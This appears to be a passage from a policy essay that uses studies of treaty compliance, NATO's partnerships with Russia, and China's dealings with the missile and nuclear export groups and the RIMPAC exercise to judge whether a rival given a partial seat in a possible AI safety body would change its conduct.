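| Average in every respect | 0.24% |
| In different clusters | 0.25% |
| In the same cluster | 0.21% |
| Equal prestige | 0.29% |
| Largest difference in prestige | 0.06% |
| Both in the smallest clusters | 0.17% |
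| At least one in the largest cluster | 0.30% |
| "Social rivals": different clusters, at least one large, similar prestige | 0.40% |
| "Social allies": same small cluster, very different prestige | 0.04% |

Prestige has the largest effect of the three. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery suggest that when one state has far more social support than the other, both can predict who would prevail, so they settle before either threatens force. Being in the same cluster has a weaker effect, which narrowly misses statistical significance in the main model. The two "social" types, rivals and allies, are hypothetical extremes, but China and the United States are closer to rivals because both belong to a great many organisations.

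The study is weak evidence that a seat in a safety body could backfire by making the rivals more equal in prestige. Prestige scores can run into the thousands, and one more body with ten members would add only about ten points. The study also treats all organisations as socially equivalent, whether they deal with security or trade.

Shared membership itself had a small effect whose direction depended on the method. In Hafner-Burton and Montgomery's main model, ten more shared organisations were associated with about 16 per cent higher odds of a dispute. When they counted only the year in which each dispute began, the same increase was associated with about 10 per cent lower odds. They are probably right to doubt that the number of shared organisations means much by itself, since the results are so unstable.

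### Do institutions change states or select them?

States choose which organisations and treaties to join, and many join the ones whose rules they already intend to follow. This can make a useless treaty look successful. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty and half of them already intend to follow its rule. Forty of those states join, as do 10 of the other 50. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 80 per cent of members will follow the rule, compared with 20 per cent of outsiders. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would credit the treaty with raising compliance by 60 percentage points.

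A related paper by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), argues that states obey most treaties without much enforcement because most treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little that states would not have done anyway. Other researchers had taken this compliance as evidence that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues argued that a deep treaty, which makes states give up something they want, creates a stronger temptation to cheat and so needs stronger enforcement. If the leading AI companies already test their models before release, governments could fully comply with a promise to keep such tests going without changing what the companies do.

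The International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a good test of the selection problem. Article VIII of its rules tells members not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions without the Fund's approval. Members could put off accepting this obligation, so researchers can compare members that had accepted it with those that had not. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons argued that they used the commitment to show markets they could be trusted, and that breaking it would damage their reputation.

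Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the states which accepted Article VIII may have differed from the others in ways researchers cannot observe, such as how determined their leaders were to keep payments free. When she tried to adjust for these hidden differences in a statistical model, the commitment seemed to have little effect of its own. On her account, the treaty mostly screened out unwilling states instead of constraining those that joined.

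Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's answer. A treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. In the example above, suppose that joining changes the behaviour of 5 of the 10 unwilling members. Members' compliance rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so the treaty's real effect is 10 points, although the simple comparison with outsiders shows 70. Simmons and Hopkins also criticised von Stein's model for its strong assumptions about how the hidden differences are distributed. They found that selection explained little of the gap between her results and those of Simmons.

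A state's preferences can also change after it signs. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) compared similar states that had and had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII. The effect of accepting depended on whether the government had since moved to the left or to the right. A promise is harder to sustain under a government that would not have made it, and an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to last through similar changes in preferences.

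The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a closer parallel to AI because cheating on it could give a state a decisive weapon. The Washington research institute CSIS notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record may partly reflect which states joined, since most members probably never wanted a bomb and states that did want one had a reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

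Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' decisions about other treaties to estimate how willing each state was to accept such commitments, then adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu argue that the treaty provides information about other states' conduct and makes the consequences of cheating worse, both abroad and in domestic politics.

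The correction depends on how accurately willingness is estimated. A government could join many ordinary treaties and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. According to a second CSIS analysis, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed or insignificant results. More studies may not settle the question, because almost every state has joined and few have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. The NPT probably has some effect, given the inspections that come with it, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

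Screening can still be useful to a government worried about its rival. In the example with 100 states, only half are willing to follow the rule, but 80 per cent of those that join are. A government that gave its rival an even chance of holding back could therefore raise its estimate to 80 per cent when the rival joined, even if the treaty constrains nobody. That is above the two-thirds it needs in the milder version of the game. But if 40 of the 50 unwilling states joined too, the government would learn nothing from its rival's joining.

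### What does this imply for a partner without full membership?

Hafner-Burton and Montgomery count only full members of an organisation, which is a common choice in this field. In data like theirs, a partner that attends every meeting looks the same as a state that has never been invited. Russia, for example, would count as an outsider to NATO throughout its years as a partner. If partnership does improve conduct, this method understates what institutions achieve, because some states in the comparison group have benefited too.

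Johnston's work gives more reason to think contact can matter without membership. He found persuasion in a regional forum that ASEAN convenes and chairs, and China takes part in that forum though it has never been a member of ASEAN. If his account is right, officials can change their minds without having a vote in the organisation that invites them. Persuasion requires the same people to keep meeting, so an occasional observer seat would probably do less than a partnership council with a permanent staff.

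The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so China could have blocked the test ban treaty there, as India did. By not blocking it, China gave others some evidence of its intentions. A partner in joint AI safety arrangements may have no power to block decisions, in which case it could not show restraint in this way.

A partner may also lack the features with the best statistical support, such as procedures for settling disputes and help in making promises credible, because organisations often reserve these for full members. The members could extend them to a partner by separate agreement. The partner would then have to accept rules it had no vote on, and a government that cares about its status may take the offer as an insult. The statistical studies can't show how often that happens, because they don't distinguish states that declined a partnership from states that were never offered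 one.

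## What did NATO's partnership offer Russia, and what did it change?

NATO and Russia tried a partnership without Russian membership for 28 years. NATO is an alliance of North American and European states that promise to defend one another, formed in 1949 to resist the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, NATO offered Russia three arrangements, in 1994, 1997 and 2002, each giving Russia a larger role than the last. The two sides still broke off contact in several crises, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended what was left of the partnership.

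### The Partnership for Peace

By 1993 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO, and US officials disagreed about whether to let them. According to *Reconsidering NATO expansion* (Marten, 2017), the Pentagon devised the Partnership for Peace partly to put off that decision. Pentagon officials wanted Russia and its former allies to train and keep the peace alongside NATO in the meantime. They also had practical worries about enlarging quickly, including the risk that hostile intelligence officers would get into NATO and steal its secrets.

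NATO launched the partnership in January 1994. Each partner listed the political steps it would take and the forces it could contribute, then agreed an individual programme of exercises, training and joint planning with NATO. Partners paid their own costs. Under NATO's framework document, they could open a liaison office at its headquarters in Brussels and send officers to a planning cell in Mons, Belgium.

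As a partner, Russia could see the technical data its troops needed to work with NATO troops, and it could exchange information on defence plans and budgets. It could also propose activities for its own programme. NATO invited partners to political and military meetings at its headquarters, but only those on partnership business. Russia could decline to take part, but it could not block anything else.

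A partner that felt directly threatened had the right to consult NATO, but NATO did not promise to act afterwards. Members have a much stronger guarantee, because they treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

Russia signed the partnership's framework document in June 1994. Its foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, was in Brussels on 1 December to sign Russia's individual programme, but he refused after NATO's ministers announced a study of how to admit new members. *Power Failure*, a conference draft by the political scientist Vincent Pouliot (2008), quotes Kozyrev's explanation that the 16 allies had negotiated their announcement at length and given it to the Russians only hours beforehand. Russia accepted its programme the following May, but Moscow now saw the partnership as a step towards NATO membership for other countries.

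### The Founding Act and the Permanent Joint Council

In July 1997 NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. Six weeks earlier it had signed the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) with Russia, after four months of negotiations between NATO's secretary general and the Russian foreign minister. The act created the Permanent Joint Council, where Russian and allied foreign and defence ministers met twice a year and ambassadors met every month. NATO's secretary general, a representative of one member state and a Russian representative chaired it jointly.

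The council gave Russia a better view of NATO's plans. Each side agreed to tell the other what security problems it faced and how it intended to respond, and to exchange information on strategy, military doctrine and budgets. Russia could propose subjects for discussion, but the two sides set the agenda together. Russia could also block joint decisions, which needed consensus, but not anything NATO decided to do alone, because the Founding Act explicitly denied each side a veto over the other's actions.

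In practice, the allies usually agreed on a position among themselves before they met Russia. Diplomats called this format "16 plus 1", and later "19 plus 1". Russia could still make proposals, but these could succeed only if the allies reopened a compromise they had just negotiated.

In the Founding Act, NATO's members also declared that they had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. NATO promised to rely on reinforcements instead of "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces", and Russia promised similar restraint. NATO's promise about troops applied only "in the current and foreseeable security environment", and the Act did not define "substantial". So NATO could decide for itself when conditions had changed, and Russia could accuse it of cheating at almost any troop level.

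The council had no inspectors, so the two sides relied on separate agreements to check each other's forces, chiefly a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. Russia suspended its obligations under that treaty in 2007, which left the Founding Act's promises in place but made them harder to verify.

### The NATO–Russia Council

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia and the United States had a common enemy. In May 2002, they and the other NATO allies agreed to replace the Permanent Joint Council with the NATO–Russia Council, where Russia sat as one of twenty states. The declaration they adopted in Rome required each state to act in its national capacity, so the allies were no longer supposed to face Russia as a bloc.

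If the allies kept to this, Russia could watch them disagree and join the argument before they reached a common position. A preparatory committee with a Russian member met twice a month, which gave Russia earlier influence over what the council discussed. Any member could call an emergency meeting. Decisions still needed consensus, so Russia had the same power to block them as any other member, including one as small as Luxembourg.

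The allies also kept the North Atlantic Council, NATO's own decision-making body, where Russia had no seat. They could still admit a new member or launch a military operation there even if Russia objected. Russia had more influence over joint projects, such as rescuing submarine crews, than over the decisions it most wanted to affect.

### Working together in Bosnia and Afghanistan

Bosnia was the first real test of cooperation between the two militaries. When NATO began air strikes on Bosnian Serb forces in 1994, the US defence secretary, William Perry, called his Russian counterpart, Pavel Grachev, after each one. He did not share the plans in advance because he feared they would leak to the Serbs. Grachev complained that Perry was informing him without consulting him. Advance notice would have shown respect for Russia, but a leak might have got pilots killed.

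From 1996, about 2,000 Russian soldiers served in the NATO-led peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Marten describes significant cooperation on the ground, but Moscow surprised the Americans by sending a hardline general outside the agreed chain of command. The two armies never learned to work together above the level of small units. Russia withdrew from the peacekeeping forces in Bosnia and Kosovo in 2003, which ended most of the daily contact between Russian and NATO soldiers.

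Cooperation on terrorism and Afghanistan lasted longer. Russian warships joined a NATO counter-terrorism patrol in the Mediterranean, and the council trained Afghan and Central Asian officers to stop drug smuggling. In 2008 Russia agreed to let non-military supplies for NATO's force in Afghanistan cross its territory. It kept that agreement after the war in Georgia later that year, when both sides were cutting other ties. Russia itself wanted to keep heroin and Islamist fighters out of Central Asia, so it would have lost something by stopping. These projects show that rivals can work together on a shared danger, but there is little sign that the work made either side more flexible on anything else.

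### Did the channel work in a crisis?

The Founding Act made the Permanent Joint Council the main place for NATO and Russia to consult in a crisis. The NATO–Russia Council took over that role, and both councils have a poor record.

| Crisis | Who suspended what | What the council did |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | Russia walked out of the Permanent Joint Council | Did not meet during NATO's bombing campaign |
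| Georgia, 2008 | NATO suspended council meetings, and Russia then froze most military cooperation | Did not hold the emergency meeting that Russia had requested |
| Crimea, 2014 | NATO suspended practical cooperation but let ambassadors keep meeting | Met in March and June, then not until April 2016 |
| Military build-up around Ukraine, 2021–22 | NATO expelled eight Russian diplomats as spies, and Russia suspended its mission to NATO | Met once, in January 2022, without agreement |

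In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo, without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia walked out of its joint council with NATO, so Russian, American and Finnish envoys negotiated the end of the war outside it. In June, Russian troops rushed to the airport in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, ahead of NATO's force, and Marten thinks the two sides came close to violence. The joint council resumed that summer, at first only to discuss peacekeeping in Kosovo.

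In August 2008 Russia was at war with Georgia, a NATO partner, and asked for an emergency meeting of the NATO-Russia Council. The Rome declaration entitled any member to such a meeting on request. Russian officials complained that the United States had blocked it, and the allies met without Russia and suspended the council's regular meetings until Russia pulled its troops back. The allies had reason to fear that an immediate meeting would look like acceptance of the invasion, but without one they lost a chance to ask Russian diplomats what the Russian army would do next. Formal meetings resumed in 2009, although Russian troops were still in two Georgian regions.

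After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, NATO ended joint projects but kept the council open, trying to punish Russia without cutting off communication. The council hardly met for two years. Seven years after the annexation, *Adapting NATO-Russia dialogue* (Ozawa, 2021) described it as effectively deadlocked over Ukraine.

The council last met on 12 January 2022, when about 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine. Russia wanted a binding promise that NATO would admit no more members. It also wanted the older allies to pull back forces they had sent to other European countries since 27 May 1997, the day the two sides signed the Founding Act. NATO refused and offered talks on arms control and military transparency instead, and Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the meeting.

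That meeting let each side hear the other's position directly, and neither could have misunderstood it. But the council could not help with a conflict of aims. Misunderstanding was a bigger danger in 1999 and 2008, when soldiers were moving quickly, but in both years one side or the other refused to meet. Both sides treated meetings as a favour they could withdraw to show anger. An incident channel for AI would have the same weakness if either government could suspend it in protest over Taiwan or chip exports.

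Lozo (2026), in *Russia's history myths unmasked*, thinks the Founding Act might officially still be in effect. Williams (2024), in *The NATO Russia Founding Act*, explains that NATO's eastern members wanted to repudiate it, but the United States, Germany and several other allies did not want to debate the question before they knew how the war in Ukraine would end.

### How diplomats saw each other

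In 2006, between the crises over Kosovo and Georgia, Pouliot interviewed 69 officials and experts in Moscow, Brussels, Washington, Berlin, London and Ottawa. He wanted to know whether NATO and Russia automatically turned to diplomacy to settle their disputes. He looked at whether the possibility of using force had disappeared, whether the two sides treated disagreements as normal, and whether they cooperated day to day.

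Pouliot's *International Security in Practice* reports mixed results. Diplomacy was the normal practice, but officials did not yet take it for granted. The main trouble was that the two sides disagreed about rank. NATO officials saw their alliance as the senior partner, with lessons to teach about democracy and security, while Russian officials saw their country as a great power and expected equal treatment. Pouliot found "two masters but no apprentice" on the council, and the two sides spent much of their effort fighting over who set the rules.

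This helps explain why years of meetings did not produce the persuasion that Johnston found among Chinese diplomats, who were newcomers. The Russians arrived with firm views about their country's importance, and in the council they kept finding that NATO did not share those views. The 2002 change from "19 plus 1" to twenty equal states formally addressed this complaint, but Pouliot still heard it in interviews four years later.

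Pouliot spoke to people who worked on NATO–Russia relations, but a few men around President Vladimir Putin made the decisions to invade Ukraine. Pouliot also wrote in 2010 that the possibility of a military confrontation had receded considerably. That judgement looked reasonable then, since even the Georgia war had not led to a standoff between Russia and NATO, but it looks much less reasonable now. NATO and Russia have still not fought each other directly, though this is probably due more to nuclear weapons than to habits of diplomacy.

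### Why did the partnership fail?

One view is that the partnership offered Russia too little. Russia got regular meetings but no say over NATO's use of force or its choice of members, so it had little to lose by walking out. In the worked game, the benefit b was too small. The history of the three arrangements seems to count against this view, because relations deteriorated after 2002 even though Russia had its best terms yet. But NATO also admitted seven more countries in 2004, including three that had been part of the Soviet Union, so the decline doesn't show whether the better terms would have worked without that enlargement.

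Nobody has described a closer partnership that both sides would have accepted. Marten argues that Russia's elites would not have been satisfied without a veto over the use of American and NATO force. NATO would never have given one to a government as unstable as Russia's was in the 1990s.

Others blame enlargement. Pouliot dates the break to December 1994, when NATO announced its study of enlargement, and he has good evidence that Russia was cooperative before then. In 1992 and 1993, Russia and the NATO countries on the UN Security Council jointly adopted more than fifty resolutions on Yugoslavia. Russia even supported sanctions on Serbia, its traditional friend, in a vote on which China abstained. In September 1994, American and Russian troops held their first joint peacekeeping exercise on Russian soil. Pouliot argues that the Russians thought NATO could not offer an inclusive partnership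 while pursuing an exclusive enlargement.

Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, treats NATO enlargement as a dilemma and not simply a mistake. The membership criteria were demanding enough that only countries committed to cooperation would bother to meet them, which is the kind of test his wider theory describes. Enlargement therefore built trust between NATO and its new members, but it damaged trust with Russia, which could not tell whether the growing alliance was hostile.

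The historian Mary Elise Sarotte criticizes how NATO enlarged more than the enlargement itself. *Not One Inch* (2021) presents the Partnership for Peace as a workable compromise. In her view, it could have let countries move closer to NATO at different speeds, without a new line between members and everyone else, and given Ukraine a place. She thinks Washington gave this up too quickly. The book's title comes from a 1990 remark by US Secretary of State James Baker, who suggested to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward if Germany reunified within it. Gorbachev never got that in writing, and the two sides have argued ever since about what it meant.

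Marten disagrees with the argument that blames enlargement for Russia's anger at NATO, mainly because of the dates. Soviet generals were attacking Gorbachev for his concessions to NATO in July 1990, before Germany reunified. By early 1993, nationalists were pressing Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, to claim special rights in other former Soviet states. In October 1993 his opponents staged an armed revolt in Moscow, and that December an ultranationalist party won 23 per cent of the vote. All of this happened before NATO decided to enlarge. Marten argues that Russia's anger came from its loss of status and would have surfaced without enlargement, and that NATO's air strikes provoked Russia more than the admission of new members did.

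She also points out that, by Russia's own figures, it sharply reduced its troops and equipment near NATO's borders between 2000 and 2010, and more slowly until 2014. A country that feared an attack from an enlarged NATO would be unlikely to do that. But Russia was also short of money and reorganising its armed forces, which may explain some of the reductions. The figures are also better evidence that Russia didn't fear an attack than that it didn't resent enlargement, since a government can deeply resent an alliance without expecting it to invade.

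Marten accepts that enlargement strengthened Russia's nationalists, so it may have helped them win an argument they could otherwise have lost. She also concedes that the disputes over Bosnia and enlargement overlapped so closely in late 1994 that nobody can tell which did more to turn Russia against the partnership then.

On a more favorable view, the partnership delayed a conflict it could not prevent. Marten suggests that joint peacekeeping may have tempered the Russian military's reaction to enlargement, and the troop reductions are consistent with that. A ten-year delay would be an achievement, especially for an inexpensive institution. But Russia was also weak for most of this period, so it would have avoided a confrontation with or without a council.

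The evidence supports a mixture of these explanations. Russian nationalism was strong before NATO made any decision, and enlargement and air strikes strengthened it. The partnership was too weak to offset their effect. The idea that Russia's course was fixed by 1993 is harder to defend. As late as June 2002, Putin said the Baltic states joining NATO would be "no tragedy", provided it brought no new military infrastructure.

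### Why one case cannot settle it

To know what the partnership changed, we would need to know what Russia would have done without it. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) stress in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement* that any verdict on enlargement depends on the same kind of counterfactual.

The rupture is only weak evidence that the partnership was useless, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a serious rupture within twenty years was 90 per cent likely without a partnership. An observer thinks partnership is equally likely to be useless or to cut that risk to 60 per cent. After a rupture, the probability that partnership is useless rises from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. The observer should be only slightly more pessimistic, because a rupture was more likely than not either way.

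Marten considers only alternatives that powerful officials really had, and looks for the point after which NATO enlargement was almost certain. She puts that point in late summer and autumn 1994, when supporters of enlargement in the White House overruled the Pentagon. Before then, the one realistic alternative was to use the Partnership for Peace to delay enlargement. She concludes that delay would not have saved relations with Russia, because NATO would still have bombed Serbia.

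The method rules out unrealistic options, such as Russia joining NATO in 1993 while its parliament was in revolt, but its conclusions about the realistic option could still be wrong. Marten infers how Russians would have reacted to Kosovo without enlargement from how they reacted with it, when many already believed that NATO had deceived them. Without enlargement, they might have been just as angry, or they might have accepted Kosovo as a serious but isolated dispute.

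### Partners that could become members

Other countries in the Partnership for Peace offer an imperfect comparison. Russia welcomed the partnership at first because Kozyrev took it for an alternative to enlargement. Poland disliked it for the same reason, and its president, Lech Wałęsa, called it a major tragedy that bordered on appeasement. Yet Poland took part in every activity it could, carried out expensive reforms, and later sent troops to help NATO and the United States in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Marten describes this as a strategy to embarrass Washington into letting Poland join NATO.

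Poland had much to gain from membership, which NATO could withhold until Poland had done what it asked. Russia had no such prospect. American officials sometimes said that it could apply one day if it became a stable democracy, but nobody in power expected it to qualify soon. If a partner in an AI safety body had no route to membership, it would be in Russia's position and would cooperate only for what the partnership itself provided.

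The comparison exaggerates the effect of prospective membership, because it has the same selection problem as studies of treaties. Poland wanted protection from Russia and had already decided to align with the West, so it would have cooperated with NATO on almost any terms. Hungary and Romania are a somewhat better test. They had quarrelled for decades over the treatment of Hungarians living in Romania, and in 1996, when both were trying to join NATO and the European Union, they signed a treaty on borders and minority rights. They might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that the prospect of membership helped. NATO also loses this leverage once a country joins, because its treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

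Finland and Sweden both joined the Partnership for Peace in 1994, worked closely with NATO for decades and applied for membership only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A partnership with NATO can evidently last without any plan for membership, provided the partner isn't a rival.

Pouliot argued in 2008 that NATO should declare itself ready to consider Russian membership, despite the risks to unity among the allies. In April that year, NATO instead promised that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, but set no date. The promise gave Russia a new grievance without protecting either country, and war began in Georgia four months later.

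## How have rivals been given partial places in other security arrangements?

NATO's partnership with Russia covered almost every security question at once, so it is hard to tell which part failed. Governments have also offered rivals narrower roles. China promised to follow the rules of a group that controls missile exports, though the group never admitted it as a member, and it joined a similar group for nuclear exports. Its navy took part twice in a large American-led exercise. The United States has also made agreements on avoiding accidents at sea, first with the Soviet Union and later with China.

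### Following the missile rules without a seat

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of governments that limit their exports of missiles and missile parts. Seven countries, including the United States and Japan, founded it in 1987. Its voluntary guidelines are strictest for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and an Annex lists the items that members should control. Zaborsky recalls in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that the founders saw China as one of the countries they wanted to keep missile technology from.

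China's missile sales soon worried the United States also. In October 1987 a Chinese-made Silkworm missile, a type China had been supplying to Iran, hit an American-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf. Washington responded by suspending a planned relaxation of its limits on high-tech exports to China. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, describes how Chinese officials denied the sales even after an American diplomat showed their foreign minister satellite photographs of the missiles at a Chinese port. The United States lifted the suspension in March 1988, when the minister said publicly that China had acted to stop Silkworms from reaching Iran. That month, American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres.

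For more than a decade, the pattern was denial followed by a vague promise. China made three main promises related to the MTCR's rules, and each time the United States lifted or waived sanctions in return. The table draws on *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* by Kan (2015), who followed these dealings for the US Congress.

| China's promise | What the United States gave | What happened next |
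|---|---|---|
| 1991–92: to abide by the MTCR's guidelines | Waived sanctions on two Chinese companies | China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| October 1994: to export no ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR's limits | Lifted the sanctions it had imposed over the M-11 | Chinese companies kept helping Pakistan to build its own missiles |
| November 2000: to help no country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | Waived further sanctions and offered to discuss satellite launches | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in 2001, and new sanctions followed |

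Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, already thought history was repeating itself when China made its second promise. The Clinton administration took eight years to conclude that complete M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan, and then waived the sanctions.

Some of the trouble came from disagreement about what China had promised. In 1993 the MTCR's members extended their guidelines to missiles meant to carry any weapon of mass destruction, and it was unclear whether China's earlier promise covered the new version. The State Department announced in 1996 that China had accepted both the guidelines and the Annex. A Senate committee later reported that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. Medeiros also blames senior American officials for exaggerating Chinese promises in public, which led people to expect more than China had agreed to.

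Chinese officials came to treat the promises as part of a wider bargain with Washington, especially over Taiwan. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, and China delivered the M-11s two months later. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before Bush's decision. But by the end of the decade, according to Medeiros, many Chinese officials saw restraint on missiles as something they could withdraw if the United States armed Taiwan.

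### Why the missile group turned China down

China published missile export controls modelled on those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in August 2002, shortly before a summit between the Chinese and American presidents. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, and Zaborsky wanted the members to accept. He expected China to ask for the right to launch American satellites again, and perhaps for a part in the International Space Station. He argued that such projects would give Chinese companies something to lose, whereas existing sanctions had little effect because most of the companies they hit did no business with American partners.

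By contrast, the critics whom Kan describes feared that membership would exempt China from some US sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct the group's decisions, which the group makes by consensus.

In the weeks before members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) met in Seoul in October 2004, the United States imposed sanctions on eight more Chinese companies. The members failed to agree on admitting China, and a US official told Arms Control Today that the Chinese did not yet meet the group's standards (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). At the next annual meeting the members avoided the question, which SpaceNews took as a sign that China had little chance of joining. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed China's application as under review in April 2026.

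China's government seems to have stopped exporting complete missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to US official sources, the Chinese state is no longer directly involved in such transfers, but companies and individuals in China still are. In April 2026 the State Department called these suppliers Iran's main source for a range of equipment used in its ballistic missile programme. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had never made a serious effort to stop these sales, and that after 20 years such neglect amounts to a choice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is unable to control its companies or unwilling to.

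### Admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports, as the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does for missiles. Its guidelines bar members from selling reactors to countries such as Pakistan, which keeps some of its nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors.

The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan claimed that in 1982 China gave his country a tested bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Over the next two decades, China tightened its nuclear export policy. It joined the NPT in 1992 and promised in 1996 to stop helping facilities closed to inspectors. In 1997 it issued nuclear export controls and promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and all under inspection.

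China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in January 2004, and the Bush administration backed it over the private objections of some of its own officials. On 5 May, China signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The NSG exempts contracts that a country signed before joining. John Wolf, the US official responsible for nonproliferation, told Congress that membership would expose China's export policy to the influence of the other members. He also admitted that the administration had not seen the Chashma contract and had not received all the information it had requested from China about other projects that China wanted to exempt. The group admitted China on 28 May.

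That missing information mattered by 2010, when Chinese companies reportedly agreed to build a third and fourth reactor at Chashma. China's foreign ministry said the deal was based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, and so also predated China's membership. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2011), by pledging to follow the NSG's guidelines, China had agreed not to export reactors to Pakistan, apart from those already under contract. American officials said that China needed an exemption and that they would vote against it, but China built the reactors without one. It has since started on a fifth. The United States accepts only the first two as consistent with what China promised.

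The United States had weakened its own position in 2008 by persuading the NSG to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, is outside the NPT. China went along with the exemption but told the group that it favoured equal treatment, which would have helped Pakistan. The reactors at Chashma are open to inspectors, although other Pakistani facilities are not, so the sales damaged the group's rules far more than anyone's security.

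### Did China change more before or after it had a seat?

China made most of the improvements in its nuclear export practices before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). After joining, it stretched an exemption to keep supplying its closest partner. This could mean that countries behave better while they are seeking membership than after they get it.

The dates don't quite fit that explanation. The United States had urged China to join the NSG since 1995, but for years China was the only major nuclear supplier that stayed out. In 1997 it wanted American nuclear technology. The two countries had signed a nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China was behaving responsibly. China made its promise about Iran just before a summit in October 1997, and President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. The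 missile controls of 2002 also came just before a summit, and two years before China applied to the MTCR. In both fields, China changed its rules when Washington was withholding something China wanted, usually something other than membership.

Pressure continued to have some effect after the MTCR turned China down. By 2006 several Chinese arms companies under US sanctions were asking for American training in export controls, and some set up offices to check their own sales. Kan regards this as evidence that the sanctions hurt. But in 2011 one of those companies, NORINCO, and two others tried to sell Libya $200 million worth of arms despite UN sanctions.

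Medeiros offers another reason why nuclear exports changed more than missile exports. Chinese officials gradually came to believe the spread of nuclear weapons threatened China too, but few of them thought missiles were especially dangerous. This resembles Johnston's account of persuasion, although Medeiros gives American pressure a larger role. If he is right, China would have kept its nuclear promises better than its missile promises whichever group had admitted it. These two cases therefore can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of officials' beliefs.

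China's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) shows how a group can waste its leverage when it admits a rival. The NSG's members could have demanded a complete list of China's existing contracts while it still needed their approval. Afterwards they could only complain, because a group that decides by consensus cannot easily discipline one of its members.

### An invitation to a naval exercise

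The Rim of the Pacific exercise, or RIMPAC, is the world's largest international naval exercise. The US Navy hosts it off Hawaii every two years. China took part for the first time in 2014 and returned in 2016 with five ships and about 1,200 people.

American law limited what China could see at RIMPAC. According to The Diplomat's *RIMPAC 2018* (2017), a defence act for 2000 forbids military contacts with China that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure". The act lists 12 prohibited areas, including advanced joint combat operations and transfers of military technology. China therefore joined submarine-rescue drills and other non-combat activities, as Naval Today's *US disinvites China from exercise RIMPAC 2018* reports.

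In 2014 China also sent an uninvited surveillance ship to monitor the exercise while its other ships took part. Erickson (2018), a specialist on China's navy, has collected reports of similar Chinese ships near Hawaii in 2012, before China was first invited, and in 2018, after the United States had withdrawn its latest invitation to China. Inviting China therefore made no visible difference to its spying on the exercise.

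The surveillance was lawful under the American view of the law of the sea, which allows foreign warships to gather intelligence outside a country's territorial waters. China objects when American ships do the same off its own coast. Erickson argues that the two navies cannot have good relations while China claims a freedom that it denies to the United States. China kept both positions while taking part in RIMPAC, which did not require it to choose between them.

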